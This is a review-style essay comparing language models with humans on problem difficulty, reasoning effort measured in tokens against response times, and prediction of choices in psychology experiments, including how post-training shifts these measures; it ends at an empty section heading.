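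LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared these results with those of two reasoning models on the same 400 tasks. They sampled ten answers per task from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B, which they ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Every version correlated with people's success rates at 0.30 to 0.34, while the versions correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82.

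Three of the four versions are GPT-OSS-120B at different effort settings, so half of the six comparisons between versions compare that model with itself. The top of that range may overstate how much different models have in common. But even the lowest correlation between versions is well above the highest correlation with people.

Noise in the human data explains only a little of the gap. About 12 people attempted each task, so a task's success rate could easily be off by 10 or 15 percentage points. We estimate a noise ceiling of roughly 0.85 from the published spread of first-attempt success rates. Dividing the correlations with people by this ceiling would raise them to between 0.35 and 0.40, still far from 1.

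Some of the gap may arise because people built each grid by clicking on cells, while the models wrote theirs as text. Of the 7,809 different wrong grids that people produced, 353 were within two cells of the correct one, and LeGris and colleagues excluded these from their error analysis as probable misclicks. People also did slightly worse on training tasks with larger grids. A task can therefore be hard for people partly because it takes a lot of careful clicking.

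People and models can also make similar kinds of mistakes even when they fail different tasks. When the same researchers reconstructed rules that could have produced the wrong grids, they found that people and models both tended to oversimplify.

### Judging difficulty and experiencing it

A model can predict which questions students will get wrong without getting those questions wrong itself. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately, using questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The difficulty figures for these questions all came from real students.

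Twenty-one models estimated how difficult each question was, given the question and its correct answer. Their estimates correlated with how difficult students found the questions at 0.28 on average. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34, so more capable models were not reliably better at judging difficulty.

To test what the models themselves found hard, they had the same 21 models answer the questions and applied item response theory, a family of methods that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The version they used, the Rasch model, assumes that

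P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the solver's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of success. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is about 73%.

The resulting difficulties correlated with those of students at 0.13 for the medical exam, 0.31 for Cambridge reading, 0.30 for SAT reading and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. The models' judgments of difficulty had almost the same average correlations on these tests, at 0.13, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41. Li and colleagues conclude that models' failures match human difficulty even less well than their judgments do, which is true if the comparison is with the best judges, such as GPT-4.1, rather than the average.

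On these exams, models differ from students mainly by solving questions that students find hard. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than nine in ten models. The figure was 32% for SAT mathematics and lower for the two reading tests. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was between 0% and 1.3%.

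This pattern also weakens the correlations. More than nine in ten models solved 76% of the medical questions, so the questions varied little in difficulty for the models. The correlation of 0.13 may be low mainly because the exam was too easy for them.

Within a single model, difficulty ratings were also largely unrelated to which questions the model failed. Given one question it failed and one it answered correctly, the average model rated the failed one as harder only about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. If a later checkpoint were better at predicting what students find hard, that would therefore be little evidence that it fails on the same questions they do.

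### Difficulty during further training

A model's internal activity may also contain information about how hard people find a problem that is missing from its answers when it is asked. Researchers can look for this information with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in that activity, fitted to predict some quantity. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to predict how hard students had found problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For the best models, the predictions correlated with student difficulty at about 0.88.

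Post-training made almost no difference to this score across the many pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in their results. No pair differed by more than about 0.02. After tuning, the score rose from 0.868 to 0.874 for Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 0.878 to 0.860 for Qwen2.5-Math-72B.

The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They saved a checkpoint at every step and fitted new probes to each one to predict problem difficulty from the model's internal activity. The model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for how difficult students found problems stayed as accurate as before or improved. But probes for the difficulty of a different set of problems, based on how often other language models solved them, got worse by up to half in the early and middle layers.

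This is some of the most direct evidence on difficulty during reinforcement learning, and it counts against the idea that such training erases information about what people find hard. But it covers a single run of 67 steps on a small model. The two sets of problems also differ in content as well as in the source of their difficulty scores, since one contains competition problems and the other school word problems. Like the teacher, a model can also have accurate information about what students find difficult while failing on quite different problems itself.

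In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict how often GPT-OSS-20B would solve each AMC problem, then correlated those predictions with how difficult the problems were for students. The correlation fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. They interpret this as a difference between what is hard for the model and what is hard for people that grows with reasoning effort.

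We find this result suggestive but hard to interpret, because the comparison uses the probe's predictions rather than the model's actual failures. As effort increased, the probe's correlation with the model's actual success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, so its predictions may have moved away from human difficulty partly because they became less accurate. In the ARC study, which used actual success rates, raising GPT-OSS-120B's effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 25% to 72%, but its correlation with people stayed between 0.30 and 0.34.

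Changing the effort setting also differs from training because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A direct test of drift would sample several answers to each problem from each checkpoint and correlate the checkpoint's actual failure rates with those of students. The AMC collection would suit this test well because it has about 4,000 problems and difficulty scores from real competitors, although the strongest models may now fail too few of the problems.

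## Whether models think longest where people do

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so late checkpoints provide little data for comparing its mistakes with people's. Thinking time can be compared even when the answers are correct. Most adults get both 4 + 3 and 47 + 38 right, but they take longer on the second. A reasoning model may likewise write a longer chain of thought for it. If a model writes most on the problems that take people longest, the same problems may be demanding for both.

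### From seconds to tokens

For people, researchers record the time between seeing a problem and answering it. A model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, so for models they count the tokens in the chain of thought. The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Average the response times of everyone who attempted a problem, and count the tokens the model wrote on it.
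2. Take the logarithm of both numbers, because a few problems take far longer than the rest.
3. Correlate the two lists across the problems in one task.
4. To compare tasks, average over the problems in each task first, then correlate the task averages.

Because of the logarithms, the correlation stays exactly the same if a model starts writing three times as much on every problem. It depends only on how much the model writes on each problem relative to the others.

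Long questions can produce a correlation on their own, since people need time to read them and models often restate them. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that question length correlated with response time at 0.67. If it also correlated with chain-of-thought length at 0.5, tokens and time would correlate at about 0.33 (0.67 × 0.5) with nothing else in common. Arthur removes this effect with a partial correlation:

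r = (r_TH − r_TL · r_HL) / √((1 − r_TL²)(1 − r_HL²)),

where T is tokens, H is human time and L is question length. In the example, a raw correlation of 0.33 becomes 0, and one of 0.50 becomes about 0.26.

### What the correlations look like

The main study is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025). An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in PNAS covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgments about everyday situations, and the ARC grid puzzles. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

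In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 within tasks, although Arthur gives a lower figure of 0.27 for relational reasoning. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the average as 0.57 and the correlation across tasks as 0.97. Both people and models thought least about arithmetic and most about the ARC puzzles.

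The correlations within tasks are better evidence than the 0.97 because they compare problems of the same kind. The 0.97 is based on only seven averages, and almost any solver would spend longer on a grid puzzle than on a sum.

Models without reasoning training can also score fairly well. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, repeated the comparison on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.64, and DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same company, averaged 0.56. Six smaller instruction-tuned models, only prompted to think step by step, averaged 0.53. Much of the match on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on training a model to reason at length. The figures also don't control for question length, so reading time may account for some of the match.

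Arthur tested abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of 120 people answered 40 questions from a set of 160. Each question gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible accounts of what happened in between. Arthur chose this task because the form of a question doesn't show how hard it is. By contrast, a syllogism containing "some" and "not" looks harder than one containing only "all", so a model could learn to write more about it even if it didn't need the extra steps.

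With question length controlled, the seven reasoning models correlated with people at 0.23 to 0.55. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, explained about 35% of the variation that any model could have explained given the noise in the human data. DeepSeek-V3 correlated at 0.20 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. With 160 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Those scores come from one answer per question. When Arthur averaged 25 answers at the developers' recommended temperature, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 0.41 to 0.55 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.23 to 0.32. Chain-of-thought length varies a lot between runs, so a checkpoint could score lower just because its lengths vary more.

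Davidson used a task with no correct answers. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, the most obvious basis for choosing was missing. People then took about 31% longer, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens.

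Across single decisions, models' token counts and people's response times correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size did not raise them, so averaging helps only when the decisions in a group share whatever makes them hard. A single response time depends heavily on who is answering and how closely they pay attention. Davidson estimates that even a prediction based on every feature of the posts would correlate with single response times at only about 0.26. A correlation of 0.9 in one study and 0.3 in another may therefore reflect different amounts of averaging rather than a difference in how humanlike the models are.

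### Whether the tokens do any work

In 2026, PNAS published three critical letters about the study. The critics mostly accept the correlations and dispute what they mean.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that if tokens record necessary work, changing the number of tokens should change the model's performance. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks under five conditions, one of which removed the chain of thought. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. In a set of 12 sums, the model also wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, while people took longer over the larger ones. They explain that the training data pair harder problems with longer worked examples, so the model has learned to write more on harder problems even though it doesn't need the extra text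 to solve them.

Hu and Wang summarise the other two letters. In one, Marin Dujmović used the example of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike while working in quite different ways. In the other, Hu argued that a chain of thought may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without recording the computation behind it.

The original researchers replied to each letter. According to Hu and Wang, the researchers defended the match as a fact about how much effort different problems require and did not claim that people and models use the same steps. They also argued that the length of a chain of thought can track difficulty even if the chain isn't a faithful record of the model's reasoning. They replied to Vankov and colleagues that token counts are linked to accuracy and rise with known sources of difficulty.

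Independent evidence suggests that many of the tokens contribute little. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer. In another experiment, strings of dots worked as well as a readable chain of thought.

The result from Vankov and colleagues is weaker than it appears because most of these tasks are easy for current models, and a problem that a model can solve without writing anything can't be used to test whether writing helps. Writing does seem to help on harder problems. Arthur found that a higher effort setting improved accuracy on the hardest third of the abductive questions.

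The length of a chain of thought may be largely a habit on easy problems, but on hard ones it probably reflects some necessary work. A model could have picked up the habit of writing more about bigger sums from worked solutions written by people. If it lost that habit in later training, the change would count as drift on this measure, but it would be a change in writing style more than in problem solving.

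### Whether the match comes from training

The GPT-OSS models have a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort. Hu and Wang tested whether it changes the match with human times, using two of these models and the same six tasks. The average correlation was almost identical at all three settings, and the correlation across tasks stayed at about 0.89. They conclude that the model learns during training how to divide its tokens among problems and that the setting only limits the total.

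The test gives this plausible reading little support. The setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic it made practically no difference. Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, favouring "no effect" by a little over two to one. And a limit on length has no effect when a model's output never reaches it, so the result may not hold for harder tasks such as ARC, which they left out.

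Their closer look at arithmetic is more useful. They compared easier and harder versions of the sums, such as adding two numbers against adding three, or sums with and without carrying. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, which counts against the claim that they write the same amount whatever the sum. This is an easy test to pass, though, because a model that writes out every step will write more when there are more steps.

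Hu and colleagues provide direct evidence about training. They tested six smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought R1 had written. These models averaged 0.34, compared with 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. They conclude that a humanlike division of effort emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation fails to pass it on.

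If this is right, it is the opposite of what the argument for drift predicts, because R1, the model with heavy reinforcement learning, is closest to people. But DeepSeek-V3's 0.56 and the instruction-tuned models' 0.53 are not far below R1, so any advantage from reinforcement learning is small. R1 is also much larger than the distilled models.

The cause of the fall is unclear too. Hu and colleagues report that distillation makes answers about 2.44 times as long, however hard the problem is. A constant multiplier can't lower a correlation between logarithms, so distillation must also have changed which problems get the longest answers. Some of that change may be noise, because each model answered only once, at temperature 0, where reasoning models are prone to repeating themselves. Arthur's results suggest that averaging several answers at a higher temperature would have raised at least some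 of the scores.

### Long successes and long failures

A correlation across problems also doesn't show what happens when a solver gets stuck. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026; not Hu's co-author) separates two things that response times mix together. Difficulty registration is spending more time on harder problems. Deliberation allocation is how a solver distributes further work after meeting a difficulty, including whether it continues or gives up.

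Two solvers can agree on the first and differ on the second. Suppose that people and a model each solve an easy puzzle 80% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time, with these average durations:

| | Solved | Failed | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, easy puzzle | 50 s | 40 s | 48 s |
| People, hard puzzle | 100 s | 80 s | 88 s |
| Model, easy puzzle | 1,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens | 1,100 tokens |
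| Model, hard puzzle | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 2,600 tokens |

The overall averages for how long people spend and how much the model writes put the puzzles in the same order. But on each puzzle, people spend longer when they succeed, while the model writes more when it fails.

Wang found roughly this pattern in the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. On 400 ARC puzzles, the lengths of reasoning models' chains of thought correlated with human times at 0.16 to 0.30 (DeepSeek-V3 scored −0.05). To compare attempts on the same puzzle, Wang fitted the regression

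log t = agent + item + β · correct + β_LRM · (correct × model) + error,

where t is seconds or tokens, "correct" is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and "model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. The item term absorbs how long each puzzle usually takes. β is then the difference in log time between successful and failed human attempts on the same puzzle, and β_LRM is how far the models' difference departs from it.

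The estimate of β_LRM was −0.66 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50), which means the ratio of successful to failed durations was about half as large for models as for people. When Wang fitted the two groups separately, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, while failed model attempts lasted about 26% longer than successful ones.

The separate fits imply a smaller gap, about 0.48, and are probably the fairer comparison. The joint regression assumes that each puzzle slows people and models by the same proportion, and most of its data come from people. If a puzzle is hard only for models, their long failures on it look like extra persistence, even though they partly reflect the puzzle's difficulty.

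Relational reasoning is a clear example of this problem. In separate fits, humans and models both took longer when they succeeded, so the reversal disappeared. The joint regression still gave a large difference of −0.97, but each model had made only five to eight errors. On intuitive reasoning, the difference was −0.41 and the separate fits showed the same pattern as on ARC, although the human result could be due to chance.

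The data also limit what "persistence" can mean here. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the model result compares different models on the same puzzle and doesn't show that any one model writes more when it fails. The human data don't identify participants, so they can't rule out that careful people are both slower and more successful, which would produce the human pattern even if nobody gave up early. People also spent some of the extra time building the answer. When Wang accounted for the number of edits they made to the grid, the time gap between successful and failed attempts fell by about half.

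On ARC, failed chains of thought contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of similar length. On relational reasoning, they contained more repetition.

Wang suggests that a solver continues while the expected gain from another step outweighs the drawbacks, which for a person are time and effort. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with a reward for correct answers that doesn't penalize length, so this training does little to make a model give up. Long failures would then be a natural result of reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it failed at relational reasoning, so the pattern isn't limited to models trained to reason at length.

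### Through a training run

These studies all compare finished models rather than tracking the measure during a reinforcement learning run. The models differ in size and training data as well as in how much reinforcement learning they received. Davidson calls for comparing models trained from the same base with and without reinforcement learning.

Wang's results suggest that such a study should sample many answers to each problem at every checkpoint. Averaging over these answers would make the correlation with human times less noisy. Comparing the successes and failures on the same problem would also show whether the model had started to keep working where people stop, which could happen without lowering the correlation.

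It would also help to know whether the extra tokens were useful. Wang proposes randomly assigning token limits to runs of the same model on the same problem and measuring its success rate at each limit. If a later checkpoint wrote more but the extra length didn't improve its success rate, its longer answers would be poor evidence that the problem had become harder for it.

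## Predicting what people choose in psychology experiments

Besides response times, psychologists have recorded tens of millions of decisions, many of them on questions with no correct answer, such as whether to take a sure payment or gamble on a larger one. A model that has learned from human text should give high probability to the decisions people make. If that probability falls during post-training, the model has drifted on this measure.

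### From experiment to transcript

Researchers rewrite psychology experiments as text so that a language model can process them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 160 experiments. Their collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's session, with the instructions followed by every trial in order, including what the person saw, what they did and any feedback. Double angle brackets mark the person's responses.

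In one sample transcript, a person chooses between two lotteries. Lottery N pays 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, while lottery U always pays 3 points. N is worth slightly more on average (3.2 points), but the person presses U.

To score a model, researchers give it the transcript up to a response and read off the probability p that it assigned to what the person did next. The penalty for that response is −ln p, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty over all N responses:

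NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p(response | everything before it in the transcript).

When a response has several tokens, such as a typed word, its penalty is the sum of its tokens' penalties. Calculating e^(−NLL) converts the average penalty back into a typical probability, so an NLL of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to people's actual responses.

In this test, the model generates no text and predicts a particular person's choices rather than solving the problem. A change in NLL is therefore direct evidence of how well the model predicts people's choices, but only indirect evidence of how it solves problems.

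### When overconfidence looks like drift

Suppose that 70% of people take the sure 3 points and that nothing in the transcript shows who will. A model that gives this option a probability of q then has an average penalty of

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to the sure 3 points | Average penalty | Penalty at the best temperature | How often the model's top choice matches a person's |
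|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.65 | 0.616 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 0.950 | 0.693 | 30% |

The lowest possible penalty is 0.611, which a model gets by matching the human share exactly. (The excess over 0.611 is the KL divergence between people's choices and the model's probabilities.) The model that gives 0.95 favors the lottery most people prefer, but its penalty is higher than the 0.693 a coin toss would get, because it gives only 0.05 to the option chosen by the 30% of people who gamble.

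The third model is overconfident, and softening its probabilities corrects this. A temperature of T divides the logarithm of the odds by T. The model's odds are 19 to 1, with a logarithm of 2.94, and dividing that by about 3.5 gives 0.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. The fourth model, in the last row, has almost the same penalty, but it is wrong about what people prefer. Softening can't bring its penalty below 0.693 because no temperature reverses a preference.

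Preference training usually narrows a model's range of answers, as Murthy, Ullman and Hu found with word colours. A later checkpoint could therefore get a worse NLL even if it ranked every option as before. A fair comparison would fit one temperature for each checkpoint on part of the data and use it to score the rest. Because the same temperature applies to thousands of different choices, fitting it can't hide real changes in preference, as it could with only one choice.

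The 0.611 figure also holds only if everyone is equally unpredictable. If 70% of people always played safe and the other 30% always gambled, a model given a few of a person's earlier choices could predict the next one almost perfectly. A model can therefore lower its NLL by using such habits, whether or not it understands the task.

### Base models against their successors

The largest comparison uses Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues released in 2026 as a successor to Psych-101. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants and adds more studies of language, economic games, moral judgment and child development. Researchers around the world contributed the transcripts after a public call. For each dataset, the organisers set aside 10% of the participants, up to 100, and scored the models only on them.

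The study compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions that had further training. For each experiment, d is the difference between the two models' penalties divided by the standard deviation of the penalties. Averaged over experiments, instruction-tuned models predicted people's choices worse than their base models did by d = 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14, and models trained to read images by 0.07. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison, with or without the models' usual chat format.

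These effects are small by the usual convention in psychology, which calls a d of 0.2 small. If penalties followed a bell curve, a random response scored by the base model would have a lower penalty than a random response scored by the reasoning model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

d is small partly because people are hard to predict, which makes any model's penalties vary widely. Centaur, which the same group trained directly on the choices in Psych-101, is a more useful comparison. On tasks in Psych-201 that were new to it, Centaur fitted people's choices better than its base model did, by d = 0.28. Ordinary post-training therefore worsens the fit by roughly 40% to 50% as much as training on ten million human choices improves it, although the two figures come from different sets of models.

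Binz and colleagues also checked whether overconfidence could explain the loss. Making a model more confident doesn't change its top choice, so overconfidence alone wouldn't change its accuracy. On experiments with a fixed set of options, they counted how often each model's top choice matched the person's, and post-trained models were less accurate here too. Some preferences must therefore have changed, so overconfidence can't be the only cause, as they say. It may still account for much of the loss in NLL. Separating overconfidence from changed preferences would require fitting a temperature for each model.

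The gap has grown over time in the Qwen family. For instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This means that post-training now removes more of the base model's ability to predict people. It doesn't mean that the newest assistants predict people worse than older ones did, because base models improved over the same generations. Heavier post-training is the obvious explanation for the wider gap, but the four generations differ in many other ways.

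The loss appeared in every domain and was largest in psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language) and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they were built to predict language.

Of these results, the reasoning result is the closest to the question of drift under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But reasoning models usually go through supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought as well as reinforcement learning, so the 0.14 can't be attributed to either one alone. The models also had to predict each response immediately, without first writing the chain of thought they were trained to produce, so some of the loss may come from using them in an unfamiliar way.

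### Repeated games and single decisions

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much more lopsided result, but only in some situations. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows whether a product is good advises a buyer 20 times. In a third game, players haggle over a price.

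The last group consists of two "matrix games", in which two players simultaneously choose between two options and a table gives the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

For each decision, the researchers took the model's probability that the person would accept, buy or cooperate, and correlated these probabilities with what people did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won:

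| Setting | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. The researchers had dropped about half of the 480 possible comparisons because at least one model put too little probability on the permitted answers or both predicted people poorly. Base models stayed ahead when these cut-offs were changed. The differences were also large. In bargaining, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.22 among the smallest models and 0.36 among the largest.

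Overconfidence is a less likely explanation here than in Psych-201. A correlation depends mainly on whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices, so exaggerated probabilities hurt its score less than they do under NLL. But a correlation also misses constant errors, so a model that overestimates everyone's probability of accepting by 20 percentage points gets the same correlation as one with the right average.

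The result reversed when people made a single decision. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 on 2,416 one-shot matrix games, leading in all 12 types of game, and won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between lotteries. Even within the repeated games, post-trained models led 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, then lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. The same reversal occurred in negotiation and persuasion.

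Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing normative accounts of behaviour, which describe what people should do, from descriptive accounts, which describe what they do. They argue that post-training on human ratings teaches a model the behaviour that people approve of. Such a model predicts well in simple one-off decisions, where people roughly follow the norm, but badly once a game has a history and people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

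As evidence, they calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28.

This evidence better supports a shift towards textbook answers than a shift towards approved behaviour, because the two can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would call cooperative or fair. Shapira and colleagues also mention that one-shot games are common in training text and that post-training may reinforce the textbook answer. This seems the more likely explanation for this part of the result.

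Base models' advantage in the repeated games also has a possible explanation that doesn't involve norms. After the first round, the transcript contains the person's earlier choices. Base models are trained only to continue text, so they may simply be better at continuing a personal pattern, such as always rejecting a first offer. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from using the history or from understanding the opponent.

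The history might also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Psych-201 includes many choices between lotteries, and base models predicted people better there, as they did in the other domains. But the Psych-201 transcripts show the person's earlier choices, while Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery on its own and compared the model with the average of about 30 people. Running both kinds of model on the same lotteries, with and without the history, would test this explanation.

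Another possibility is that post-trained models answer as themselves and don't try to predict the person. Instructions alone don't seem to correct this, since base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked the models to predict what a human would do.

### Results in the other direction

Earlier studies found that human feedback made models more humanlike. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments and calculated ten measures of each model's behaviour. One experiment measures risk-taking by offering money for each pump of a balloon, all of which is lost if the balloon bursts. The researchers scaled every measure so that 0 was random behaviour and 1 was the average person's behaviour.

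They then treated each model's ten scores as a point in ten-dimensional space and measured its distance from the human point. Models trained with human feedback were 11.7% closer on average. Coda-Forno and colleagues also report that these models were about twice as close, but that figure comes from a two-dimensional plot, which they acknowledge distorts distances. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, which covers 40 models.

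The 11.7% comes from comparing two groups of different models. The group with feedback training included GPT-4 and Claude, while the other contained many variants of Llama 2 that differed mainly in how much text they could take as input. Size and developer could therefore explain some of the difference. Llama 2 70B and its chat version are a closer match. In the balloon experiment, one never took a risk and the other always risked everything, whereas people do neither.

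CogBench also measures something different from Psych-201. The models made their own choices instead of predicting a person's, and the researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model always took its most probable option. In the lottery example, the models that gave the sure payment probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 would behave identically, so becoming overconfident through human feedback would not lower a model's score on this test.

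The second study directly contradicts the finding that post-training hurts most on language tasks. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, an instruction-tuned version and one trained with human feedback. The tasks tested subject–verb agreement, whether sentences sounded acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained with human feedback had the most humanlike answers and errors. It was also less certain where people disagreed more, the opposite of what overconfidence would produce.

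One way to reconcile this with Psych-201 is that early base models often failed to give the kind of answer a question required. Feedback training would then make their answers more humanlike simply by getting them to do the task. A Psych-201 transcript removes much of this advantage because the person's earlier responses give the base model examples of the kind of answer required. The age of the models may also matter. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the loss from instruction tuning was close to zero as late as Qwen2.

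*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether more capable models are less humanlike in general. The researchers ran 258 experiments on everyday reasoning with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions have no right answer, such as how much each person is to blame for an accident. For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's.

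Larger and newer models predicted people's choices better. The best model reached an R² of 0.59 on experiments presented as text. Comparing two halves of the human participants with each other would give 0.93 after correction for sample size. Among open models, size explained most of the improvement on text, and release date had no detectable additional effect.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that superhuman ability makes models less humanlike and found none. In the 11 experiments with a measure of accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro resembled people more where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (r = 0.72). But it averaged 73% correct against 79% for people, so these experiments provide little evidence about models well above human level. A model's fit to people would naturally improve as its accuracy caught up with theirs.

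These results are compatible with post-training making models less humanlike, because CogGym compares models with one another and not with their own base versions. If each new base model is more humanlike than the last, the finished models can improve from year to year even if post-training lowers the fit every time. Comparing average answers also doesn't reveal overconfidence. When Wu and colleagues sampled a model repeatedly, its answers varied so little that they asked it to state the spread of human answers instead.

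### Biases that come and go

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. A model that gives "10 cents" a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6 each time a person gives that answer, so learning to solve the problem can greatly worsen its NLL. Binz and colleagues suggest that training causes this kind of change by overwriting human shortcuts.

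They cite earlier studies in which language models showed humanlike biases that faded in newer models with more post-training, but the evidence is mixed. One study they cite found amplified biases in models' moral decisions, and Shapira and colleagues cite work in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the base models did not have. In CogBench, almost every model learned much more from good news than from bad, a bias that people share to a lesser degree.

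Counting a model's biases is a poor way to measure its drift from human behavior. If a change of wording shifts people's choices by 20 percentage points, a model that shifts by 40 points is as far from the human result as one that doesn't shift at all, even though the first is more biased than people and the second is less. To measure drift, researchers need to compare the size and direction of each bias with the human figures at each checkpoint.

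### Training a model to predict people

Centaur shows that further training can also make a model predict people's choices better. Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts in Psych-101, holding back 10% of the participants for testing. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the human responses counted toward the training loss, so the model did not learn to predict the instructions.

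On the held-back participants, Centaur's NLL was 0.44, against 0.58 for the base model. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.56 for the base model. Specialised cognitive models, which psychologists write as equations for one kind of task, had an average NLL of 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Three other versions of Llama, with further training for instructions, reasoning and general use, predicted people's choices no better than the base model.

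The gain carried over to experiments that Centaur had not seen:

| New experiment | Centaur | Base model | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

This and the later result of d = 0.28 on new tasks in Psych-201 make it unlikely that every kind of post-training reduces the fit to people. Supervised fine-tuning on what people did improves the fit, while training for helpful or correct answers seems to reduce it.

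### What Centaur's predictions rest on

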